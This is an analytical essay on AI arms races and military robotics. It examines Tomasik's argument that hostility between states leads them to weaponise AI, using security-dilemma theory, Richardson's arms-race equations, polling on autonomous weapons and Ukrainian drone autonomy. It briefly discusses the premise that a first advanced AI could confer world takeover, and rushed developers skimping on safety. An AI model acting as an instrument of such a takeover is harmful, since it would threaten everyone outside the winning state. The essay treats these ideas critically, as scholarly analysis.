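# An AI arms race and military robotics: how hostility between states could lead them to weaponise AI

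## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI arms race is a contest in which rival states use artificial intelligence (AI) to build up military power unusually fast, each in response to the other. People use the phrase both for competition over military drones, robot vehicles and self-guiding weapons, and for competition to build a machine that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether either contest is an arms race, what a winner would gain, and how much danger comes from the racing itself.

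Brian Tomasik's short essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, last revised in February 2016) connects these matters in one argument. He wanted to know whether donors who worry about advanced AI should also fund better relations between states. His argument has the following steps, which he did not number.

1. Governments will come to control, or at least steer, the most capable AI.
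2. Greater hostility makes governments more inclined to use that AI as a weapon.
3. Whoever builds the first advanced AI can take over the world.
4. Rivals who believe this will race, and will take risks with safety and with peace in order to win.

Hostility between states therefore raises the chance of catastrophe.

Tomasik gave several paragraphs of reasons to expect government control, though he called it only "reasonably likely". He asserted the claims about weapons and about taking over the world in one sentence each. To support the claim about risk-taking, he relied on *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which competing teams skimp on safety to improve their chances of winning. He also granted that arms races speed up innovation, which is good when the invention is useful and harmless, but he did not think general AI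 fit that description.

### Forerunners

Most of the reasoning is older than the essay. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the physicist Mark Gubrud (1997) wrote mainly about machines that would build goods molecule by molecule and copy themselves, but he also argued that advanced AI could create much the same dilemmas without them. He thought dependence on people had limited arms production in the Cold War. However much people hate the enemy, they get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest and sometimes resist. If computers replace them in mines, factories and headquarters, a state has a war machine that it can order into action without delay or refusal.

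Gubrud found it implausible that any nation would get far enough ahead to disarm all the others, but he thought rivals' fear of this was the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnology race. If the same holds for AI, premise 4 can be true even when premise 3 is false, because the people in charge need only suspect that the winner takes everything.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examined an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones. He thought that human reluctance or active prevention was most likely to stop it. In a footnote, he described discussing with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the military or another branch of government might step in to prevent such AI. The consensus was that they would not, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power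 got there first. A Chinese machine would look far riskier to Washington than an American one. This was one conversation, with no tally of opinions, but it shows that distrust is enough to motivate this reasoning, even with little hatred. Scholars describe a similar problem as the security dilemma, where one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe.

Shulman (2011) countered the hope that humanity would choose restraint by arguing that a lead in AI may translate into overwhelming military advantage, and that an arms race pushes states away from restraint. Two years later, Tomasik stated without qualification that such a lead would bring control of the world. Bostrom calls a lead that large a decisive strategic advantage, but Tomasik's essay does not show that AI would confer one.

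Gubrud had meanwhile turned to robots. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, he foresaw robotic armies facing each other under AI systems too complex for anyone to understand, until "sooner or later, our luck will run out." In *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he traced the worry to 1988, when a US Navy air-defence system shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Human error seems to have been decisive, but he also blamed excessive reliance on complex automation under time pressure. He feared that networks of autonomous weapons, designed in secret by hostile teams, could start a war by accident and then escalate it faster than anyone could follow, a scenario that doesn't require machines as intelligent as people.

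### General AI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems, conscious or not, that could replace a human brain in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he got the phrase from his colleague Shane Legg as the title for a 2005 book and heard of Gubrud only some years later.

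There is no agreed threshold for what counts as AGI. Some computer scientists think language models, the programs behind chatbots, already qualify, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described researchers who were still trying to replace vague definitions with more measurable ones. This disagreement matters for premise 3 because, if today's chatbots count as AGI, companies have already built it and none of them has taken over the world.

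So the premise has to be about superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, defines superintelligence and human-level AI as the same thing, but Chalmers separated them. He used "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one beyond it and "AI++" for one far beyond it. To get from each level to the next, he argued that a system better at designing systems can design one that is better still. He noted that other abilities, such as making weapons or taking over the world, would grow only as far as they are correlated with this design ability. How closely any given ability is correlated with it was, he said, a substantive question.

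Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, whether or not those intentions are good. Hostility between states could therefore lead a rushed developer to build a system that pursues something nobody wanted, or a careful one to build a system that does exactly what a hostile government wants. Tomasik worried about both. He doubted that a country in a Cold War mood would build AI along the lines of "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He expected the builders to object to including the enemy's wishes. He conceded that a perfect version might include them anyway, since people would become more enlightened in the process, but he thought cruder schemes, such as a vote among the builders' own citizens, were more likely to leave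 them out.

### Robots, weapons and the loop

A military robot is an unmanned machine that moves, senses or fights for an armed force, whether or not a person controls it. In *How can we limit the threat posed by military robotics?*, Mark Gubrud (2013) counts drones, small ground robots and undersea vehicles as military robots, and notes that full autonomy would require much more sophisticated AI.

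An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The US Defense Department used nearly the same words in 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*. Many military robots don't meet this definition, including any drone whose pilot decides when to fire. It does cover some weapons that hardly look like robots, such as the American CAPTOR mine, which stayed in place until a submarine passed and then launched a homing torpedo at it.

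Specialists describe the human's place by reference to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing.

- With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person decides that it should. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a sentry gun for the demilitarised zone, finds and tracks people with infrared cameras. It could reportedly have run by itself, Hackaday (2016) wrote, but the government kept a person in control.
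- With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The American Patriot air-defence battery can work this way: in its automatic mode it fires at incoming missiles unless the crew intervenes.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. The usual example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish cross between a small drone and a bomb, which according to Common Dreams (2021) might have attacked people autonomously in Libya's civil war. The "might" matters, because whether the drone chose its own targets there remains in doubt.

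These categories are less firm than they sound. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, also from Marine Corps University, describes operators moving from in the loop to on the loop, and then off it as the machines become too fast for them. A person can also stay in the loop and contribute nothing. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that an operator overwhelmed with data ends up pressing "accept" repeatedly. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* singles this out as their most practical point.

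Official wording adds to the confusion. The Pentagon's 2012 directive asked only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and never explained what was appropriate, as Gubrud pointed out in IEEE Spectrum, though many accounts say it requires a human in the loop. It also exempted "semi-autonomous" weapons from special certification. On his reading, that label covered the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile as long as a person first selected the group of ships to attack, even though the missile searches a wide area of sea and uses its own computers to tell warships from civilian vessels.

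### Two races

The race to field armed robots and the race to build general AI differ in what the winner gains. A state with better drones wins more engagements until its rivals copy or counter them. Premise 3 makes sense only for the general AI race, where the winner's advantage is supposed to be permanent. The accidental war Gubrud describes, however, could result from the robot race alone.

Tomasik linked the two by guessing that robots were a reasonable place for general AI to emerge first. A robot needs clear goals and has to act effectively in the world, while Facebook's image classifier and Google's search engine could work without most human faculties. He thought military robotics was one of the most likely reasons for states to race to build robots. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) took a similar view from a military perspective. It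 predicted that the first machines would be fairly simple and cheap, but that states afraid of losing their advantage would push for more, and that the race "will produce stronger AI".

Instead, the most general systems of 2026 grew out of language models, which learn by predicting text and need no body. Companies built them for programmers, offices and the public. Armed forces adopted them afterwards, deeply enough that the Pentagon ended up in a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over the terms of use. When Tomasik last revised his essay, there were already signs that commercial development would come first. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, acknowledged that the United States had no monopoly on the information technology behind its new weapons, and Gubrud added that commercial markets by then drove that technology more than military needs did.

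Evidence about a race in military robotics does not automatically apply to a race to build superintelligence, or vice versa. A parade of new drones, for example, is weak evidence of who will build superintelligence. But the two races share inputs, especially chips and software, and governments that distrust each other in one will probably distrust each other in the other.

### Do governments control the most capable AI?

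The commercial origin of general AI weakens Premise 1 most. Tomasik expected the US military to confiscate the leading project from Google or Facebook at some point, unless the military was already ahead in secret. He cited the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as proof of what the American state can do when it tries. He also quoted Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, as saying that governments would have more resources than any private company once they got serious about AI. Private research could escape confiscation if AI advanced suddenly before anyone noticed, if the developers stayed hidden, or if they moved to a country that would shelter them.

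Tomasik posted the first version of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* on the forum LessWrong, where readers suggested further reasons why governments might not lead AI development. Governments might overlook the technology until it was too late. They might also be bad at developing innovative software, since many of the best engineers would rather earn $150,000 at Google than $200,000 working for the government. One reply was that this hardly mattered, because a government that saw the danger could ban private development, just as it bans the private sale of advanced weapons.

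None of these guesses fits 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field openly, governments have noticed, and nobody has confiscated anything. At the end of October, Spencer Ackerman was still calling for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). His main concerns were jobs, freedom and the power of a few owners, not a foreign rival. Adam Thierer had argued the opposite in June in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that every big technological change prompts such calls. If control means ownership, the premise has not come true in the United States.

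Washington does have other ways to influence the industry, including buying shares. Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security Officer* (2026) puts the total since January 2025 at $30.8 billion across 49 equity and similar deals. Lisa Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts stakes in 40 companies and calls them bids for control. But the best-known deal, for 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, gives the government very little control, because it received no board seat or right to information and agreed to vote with the board.

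Threats look more effective. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the administration imposed export controls on one of the leading AI companies this year with little or no justification. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said that it would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". Cato adds that the government denies having any system of approval before release but has kept ways to block a model or pull it from the market. Cato is a libertarian institute and quick to see overreach, but even allowing for that, a power to stop a release comes far closer to premise 1 than a silent shareholding does.

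China may be closer still. Observer describes "military-civil fusion", a decade-old strategy of organising commercial activity to serve national power, under a commission that Xi Jinping chairs. The article is an American opinion piece arguing a case about Nvidia's board. It describes how the system is meant to work, but does not show that Beijing directs any particular laboratory.

Outright nationalisation would make the premise true, but the argument needs less. Hostility between governments can turn AI into a weapon as soon as a government can order a system built, forbid its release, or put it to military use against the developer's wishes. A "golden share", which the business professor Kim Sung-jae lists among current proposals in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, would let a government veto a release when public safety is under threat. If Cato is right, the United States already has an improvised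 version of that veto. The quarrel with Anthropic is partly about military use. So premise 1 is false as a prediction of confiscation, but at least partly true in the weaker form that Tomasik also allowed, in which governments "partner closely with Google".

He would not have been reassured if the premise had failed altogether. He thought a race between governments could easily be preferable to a "Wild West" among a dozen private developers, where compromise might be impossible. He also thought governments that recognised the problem could at least halt private work. At present, several companies compete inside each of two rival states, and neither government has halted their work.

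## How hostility between states leads them to arm with AI

Premise 2 of Tomasik's argument is that greater hostility makes governments more inclined to use AI as a weapon. It seems the easiest of the four premises to accept, because people buy weapons against neighbours they hate or fear. But states have also armed heavily against each other with little hatred, and bitter enemies have sometimes left terrible weapons unused. The premise therefore needs some account of how much hostility adds to the arming that would happen without it.

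### Arming out of fear

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that because states have no government above them to protect them, a state that worries about attack builds up its power. Its neighbours cannot be sure that the new power is only for protection, so they build up theirs. The first state ends up no safer and has to build again, even if none of the states wants anything that belongs to another.

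Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, used two variables to explain why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others.

- Whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis proposed asking if a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and if it pays to strike first once both have armed.
- Whether others can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A fortress cannot cross a border. A tank division can hold a line or invade, and it looks the same either way.

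The situation is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones, because a peaceful state then has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor and has good reason to use them early. If defence has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look different, a state can make itself safe without frightening others. The mixed cases are less dangerous than the first. If attack has the advantage but the weapons look different, an aggressor's purchases at least give warning. If defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, states will misread each other, but each can counter the other's build-up for less than it cost.

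Beliefs about these variables matter as much as the facts. In 1914, most of Europe's general staffs expected a quick attack to win and planned for one, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage for most of the next four years.

### Can anyone tell defensive AI from offensive AI?

AI does badly on Jervis's test of whether states can tell arms apart. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". They add that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but its photograph of a data centre won't show whether the computers inside are designing drugs or planning air strikes.

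The same software can serve defence or attack. A program that recognises vehicles in aerial video can warn of an invasion or pick targets for one. A drone that needs a pilot's permission to fire may need only new code to fire without it, and a government could load that code just before a war. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that limits on such weapons would be very hard to verify with traditional arms-control techniques. Defensive systems can also look like preparation for attack. A perfect missile defence would protect a country's cities, but it would also remove its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

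It is much less clear whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect it to help attackers, for example by inventing new biological weapons or by finding the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear retaliation depends on. They also cite James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if the attacker had superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to wipe out any lead.

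Both camps may be right at different times. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), argued that more investment by both sides can favour attack at first and defence later. Suppose a program has 20 security flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that he finds and the defender misses. If the chance is 10 percent, the attacker has an average of 1.8 usable flaws. The average rises to 5 at 50 percent, then falls to 1.8 at 90 percent and 0.2 at 99 percent. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help the attacker until both sides find half of them, and help the defender after that. This calculation assumes that defenders repair flaws as soon as they find them, which many do not.

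A government that cannot tell where it is on this curve will probably prepare for the dangerous part. The security dilemma over AI can therefore be severe even if defence eventually gains the advantage.

### Richardson's arms race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, turned this sort of spiral into mathematics. Let x be one state's level of arms and y its rival's. In the simplest version, where the two states are alike, the equations are:

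dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left-hand side is how fast a state's arms grow. The term with k is the state's reaction to its rival's arms, the term with a is the burden of paying for its own arms, and g is its standing grievance, which leads it to arm even if the rival is unarmed.

If both states start at the same level, x and y stay equal, and each state's arms grow at the rate g − (a − k)x. If a is larger than k, growth stops when x = g/(a − k).

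| Case | a | k | g | Level at which arms settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
| Grievance doubles | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| Grievance doubles and reaction rises | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 20 |
| Burden of cost falls | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 10 |
| Reaction equals burden | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | None |

When k reaches 0.5, the restraint from cost just cancels the reaction to the rival, and grievance adds the same amount of arms each year indefinitely. Above 0.5, the growth accelerates. If k is already close to a, a small rise in k can therefore increase arms far more than a large rise in g.

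Hostility can raise g through old quarrels and k through distrust, since the same rival tank looks more threatening in the hands of a government one suspects. With no grievance, arms shrink to nothing if k is below a, but if k is above a, any existing arms set off a race, which is the purest form of Herz's dilemma.

Hostility on one side is enough to make both states arm. If one state has a grievance of 2 and the other has none, and a and k keep their starting values, their arms levels settle at 6.25 and 3.75 respectively. The total is 10, the same as when each has a grievance of 1.

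AI is also hard to count, so suppose each state overestimates the other's arms by half. Its reaction of 0.3 then has the same effect as one of 0.45, and arms settle at 20 instead of 5, though neither state has become more hostile. American politicians made a much larger mistake around 1960, when they warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour while the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. Low costs can also raise the level at which arms settle. Companies have already paid for much of the research behind military AI, and copying software costs almost nothing, so a is probably lower for AI than for warships.

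Richardson also let g be negative, to represent goodwill from trade and cooperation. If k is 0.6, a is 0.5 and g is −1, two states that each start with less than 10 units of arms will disarm, while two that each start with more will race. This suggests that donors could help prevent a race by funding better relations, but only if they start before the states have built up too many arms.

In the model, neither state plans ahead, bluffs, negotiates or decides that it has enough. Richardson described it as what people would do if they did not stop to think. It measures arms with a single number, so it cannot represent Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, or a sudden breakthrough that makes old weapons useless. It also leaves out domestic politics, third countries and war. Richardson's best-known evidence was the defence spending of the two European alliances between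 1909 and 1913. The yearly increases fell close to the straight line that his equations predict, but there were only four of them, and many other theories would fit four points.

### Two frightened states and one conqueror

The equations also treat every rival alike, although a state's best response depends on what its rival wants. Suppose two states both want only safety, and each gives a value of 4 to both holding back, 3 to being the only one with the weapon, 2 to both having it, and 1 to facing an armed rival without it. With these values, each state does best by matching what it expects the other to do, and it should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back.

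Restraint helps in this case because it changes what the rival expects. It works even better if it involves a sacrifice that a state planning an attack would not want to make. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut half a million troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, the forces an invasion of the West would have needed. Western governments had dismissed many Soviet speeches about peace, but they found the withdrawal of tanks much harder to dismiss.

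Now suppose that one state wants conquest. It arms whatever the other state does, and it would most like its victim to be unarmed. The peaceful state then gets 1 by holding back and 2 by arming, so it should arm. Restraint may even make things worse by persuading the conqueror that an attack would meet little resistance, as Britain and France learned with Germany in the 1930s. People who fear another 1914 tend to recommend reassurance, while those who fear another 1938 tend to recommend strength. Each policy is sensible against the right opponent, although historians still argue about how far fear or ambition drove Germany in 1914.

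A government usually does not know which case it is in, and Jervis's first variable determines how much that ignorance matters. If attack has a large advantage, lacking the weapon when a rival has it is much worse, say −3 instead of 1. A peaceful state will then hold back only if it is more than 83 percent sure that its rival will too. If it sees even a one-in-five chance that the rival is a conqueror, it can be at most 80 percent sure, so it will arm against a neighbour who is probably harmless. Hostility makes this worse by raising the state's estimate of that chance.

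AI makes it hard for states to escape mutual suspicion by signalling restraint. Withdrawing a tank division is a sacrifice that rivals can observe, but a promise to leave a capability out of a program is easy to make and outsiders can barely check it. Governments also judge a rival's intentions on weak evidence, such as whether it is a dictatorship. Repression at home is bad in itself, but some repressive governments leave their neighbours alone and some democracies invade other countries.

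### Public support when a rival builds the weapons

In 2016, Horowitz ran two survey experiments to test whether Americans become keener on AI weapons when an enemy has them. He gave different groups different information before asking about autonomous weapons. He used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit, not a cross-section of the country. Charli Carpenter noted in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that when respondents got no special information, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly when Horowitz said that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and support for using them rose when he said that they would protect American troops.

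Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, called this leading the respondents. She wrote that Horowitz had given them reasons to like the weapons but no scenarios in which robots malfunctioned or killed civilians. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons, and that nobody forms opinions about war without context. Carpenter has a good case if the aim is to find out what the public conscience requires, which was the legal question they were debating. Horowitz's design is better for premise 2, which is about what happens to opinion when somebody points to an enemy.

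He later overstated the result. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him as saying that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations developed the weapons first, support rose to 53 percent, but 32 percent still objected, according to Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) adds that strong support rose by 13 points to 25 percent. Because the poll was not a randomised experiment, some of the shift may come from asking one question after the other.

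Hostility may not be the only reason people support arming with AI. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a later experiment with 2,500 respondents in the United States, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rises when people learn that rivals *or allies* are already developing them. It interprets this as evidence that security concerns can override a taboo. But countries don't need to arm against their allies, and a wish to keep up with everyone else would also explain why support rises when allies develop these weapons.

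Public support for autonomous weapons may depend less on who the enemy is than one would expect. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of opponent made no significant difference, though both were hostile. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did change people's answers, and in similar ways across the four countries. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found the same sensitivity among 999 Americans who had to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a UN-mandated operation against insurgents. Support shifted quickly towards the autonomous drone once its risk of misidentifying a target was even slightly lower.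 Greater accuracy can therefore increase support for autonomous weapons without any increase in hostility towards the enemy.

Hostility toward other states is a real but secondary factor in public support for military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, about six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkishness, a general readiness to use military force. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, but these correlations cannot show that distrust caused the support. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries.

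People also distinguish between having such a weapon and using it. In an American poll by ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, only 21 percent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, but 71 percent agreed that the country should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use them. These answers reflect the security dilemma, because most people want the weapon only in case somebody else has it, and a rival cannot see their reasons. People can also want the weapon and still support a ban. In the experiment with 2,500 Americans, competition from other countries did not change support for international limits, and Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that about three-quarters of both Republicans and Democrats want the US government to work on a treaty against lethal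 autonomous weapons.

All of this concerns citizens, who do not order weapons. Public approval makes it easier for a government to arm, but most defence ministries do not wait for it.

### Enemies that held back

Hostility between states does not reliably lead them to use a technology as a weapon. In the Second World War, the armies in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield, apart from a few incidents, some of them disputed. Gas had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, and by 1939 the main powers hated and feared each other at least as much as they had then. Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had stocks of gas, and only Germany had nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the other side had.

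Fear of retaliation explains much of why Germany and the Allies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. In 1943 a German chemist wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. In July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to consider drenching German cities with gas, and they advised against it, partly because Germany could do the same to Britain. Scruples alone cannot explain the restraint, because Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, where their opponents could not retaliate with gas, and the Nazi state murdered millions of people in gas chambers. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) adds that armies prefer weapons that suit the way they already fight, and that most officers thought gas a nuisance.

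This history supports only part of premise 2. Hostility led the powers to build the weapon at great expense, but not to use it against enemies who could retaliate.

That kind of restraint would probably be weaker for autonomous weapons. If one army lets its drones choose their own targets, its enemy can do the same without causing new harm to either side's cities, so both have less to fear from retaliation. Violations are also harder to detect than gas attacks, which soldiers notice at once, because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person chose its target. AI-directed attacks on power grids are more like gas attacks, since both sides have grids to lose.

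Blinding lasers are a different case, because governments prohibited them in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The United States cancelled a laser rifle that year, and a Chinese company had already offered a blinding weapon for sale. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* lists them among the weapons that international law tries to forbid, though not every state has accepted the rules, and argues that norms like these affect how states fight. But the ban is an easy test of that argument. States gave up little, because the weapons had limited military value and armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. The Cold War had also just ended, so states had less reason than usual to fear each other.

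### Motives that need no enemy

States would still have some reasons to buy military AI if hostility between them fell. The most obvious is to keep their own soldiers alive. When Carpenter asked people in 2013 to explain their views in their own words, the vast majority of those who supported autonomous weapons said they wanted to protect their own side's forces. Very few mentioned civilians or any other humanitarian reason. Protecting soldiers matters only if a government might have to fight, but its opponent might be a militia that it regards as merely a nuisance.

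States also arm with AI because armies have trouble finding recruits. *Algorithmic Aversion?* lists lower staffing needs among the expected advantages of autonomous weapons, along with speed and less dependence on radio links that an enemy can jam. It names Singapore, Israel and South Korea beside the great powers as leaders in the technology. Singapore has a small population and no open enemy, so it is a better example of this motive than Israel or South Korea, which need to save manpower but also have enemies to arm against.

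States also buy weapons for prestige. Scott Sagan, in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), argued that security explains some nuclear programmes but that domestic politics and national status explain others, with France's bomb as his main example of status. Prestige may also lead states to arm with AI, since governments like to announce that they lead the world in it. Its influence is hard to measure, because governments that want prestige will nearly always say they want security.

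Wars elsewhere also push states to arm with AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars speed up competition by showing which AI systems work in battle and by spreading that knowledge. They cite 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. An army that watches a cheap drone destroy an expensive tank wants the drone, or a defence against it, whatever it thinks of the countries at war. They write that the effect on the likelihood of war between great powers depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence.

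Better relations between governments would not remove these motives. In Richardson's terms, diplomacy can lower k and g, but a country with too few recruits will want robots even when g is zero. Hostility is still likely to affect how fast states buy the weapons and whom they target.

Industry lobbying is harder to separate from hostility because it can create hostility. A company that sells AI to the military, or that wants to avoid regulation, benefits when politicians believe that a rival is about to overtake them. Rendall and colleagues say that the tech industry does much of the lobbying behind the American story of an AI race with China, and compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that actors associated with the United States were almost entirely responsible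 for creating and promoting the claim that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Some of these actors probably believe it. A company that benefits from a warning may also be right, as arms manufacturers occasionally were about the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues also warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel that it has to start once the United States acts as though the race is on.

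## Military robots and whether states are in an arms race

An army can protect its soldiers by having them steer machines from a bunker. But remote control has weaknesses, and each one gives the army a reason to leave more of the work to software, regardless of how hostile it is toward its enemy.

### From remote control to autonomy

In Ukraine, the most pressing weakness of small attack drones is the radio link. The pilot steers by the video the drone sends back, so an enemy who jams the signal can make it miss. *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones* (Hunder, October 2024) reported a Ukrainian official's estimate from that July that most drone units hit their targets only 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent. The official expected AI to raise the rate to about 80 percent. Each hit would then take an average of 1.25 drones, down from two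 or three for most units.

The pilot of one of these drones usually picks a target on a screen, and the AI only keeps the drone pointed at it if the link fails. In 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones from seven manufacturers. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers managed this in two out of three attempts. If each attempt had an even chance of success, about half the manufacturers would have failed, so the result fits the forecast of 80 percent fairly well, though a test range is easier than a battlefield. The ministry also said that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold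 This Year, MoD Says* repeats the ministry's claim, so it is not independent confirmation. Even after a tenfold rise, such hits may be a small share of the total.

Armies can also avoid jamming by using drones that trail a thin glass-fibre cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands and gives the enemy no signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are now of this type, up from about a fifth. The cable keeps a person in control until impact. But it limits the drone's range and can snag, so jamming still pushes armies towards autonomy for long flights and for fast combat in the air.

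Even without jamming, an army can run out of pilots. Each remotely controlled drone needs at least one pilot for the whole flight, so twice as many drones in the air need twice as many pilots. In October 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that it had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and that deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). Few armies could train pilots at that rate or find enough people to watch the video. Kempkey and colleagues report that Ukraine's Avengers software scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, which is more than one a minute.

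Some weapons are also too fast for a person to counter. Russia began sending large numbers of jet-powered drones in July 2026. UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones* reports that a Ukrainian air force spokesman counted 2,800 in August and more than 3,500 in September. He said that Ukraine shot down about 40 percent of them in July, 60 percent in August and as many as 85 percent on some later days. To keep the number that got through from rising between August and September, Ukraine would have had to raise its rate from 60 to at least 68 percent.

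The LITAVR, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, has a declared top speed of 350 kilometres an hour, or 97 metres a second. If the video delay and the pilot's reaction together take half a second, the drone flies another 49 metres before any correction reaches it. In the final approach the pilot therefore controls only the speed and software does everything else, according to *Defense Ministry speaks about Ukrainian LITAVR interceptor drone with homing system*. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) gives bad weather and human error as further reasons for this design. The United States had reached a similar conclusion about incoming missiles decades earlier. In the 1980s it fielded the Patriot and a rapid-firing ship's gun, both of which can shoot faster than any person could, as Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons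 Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*.

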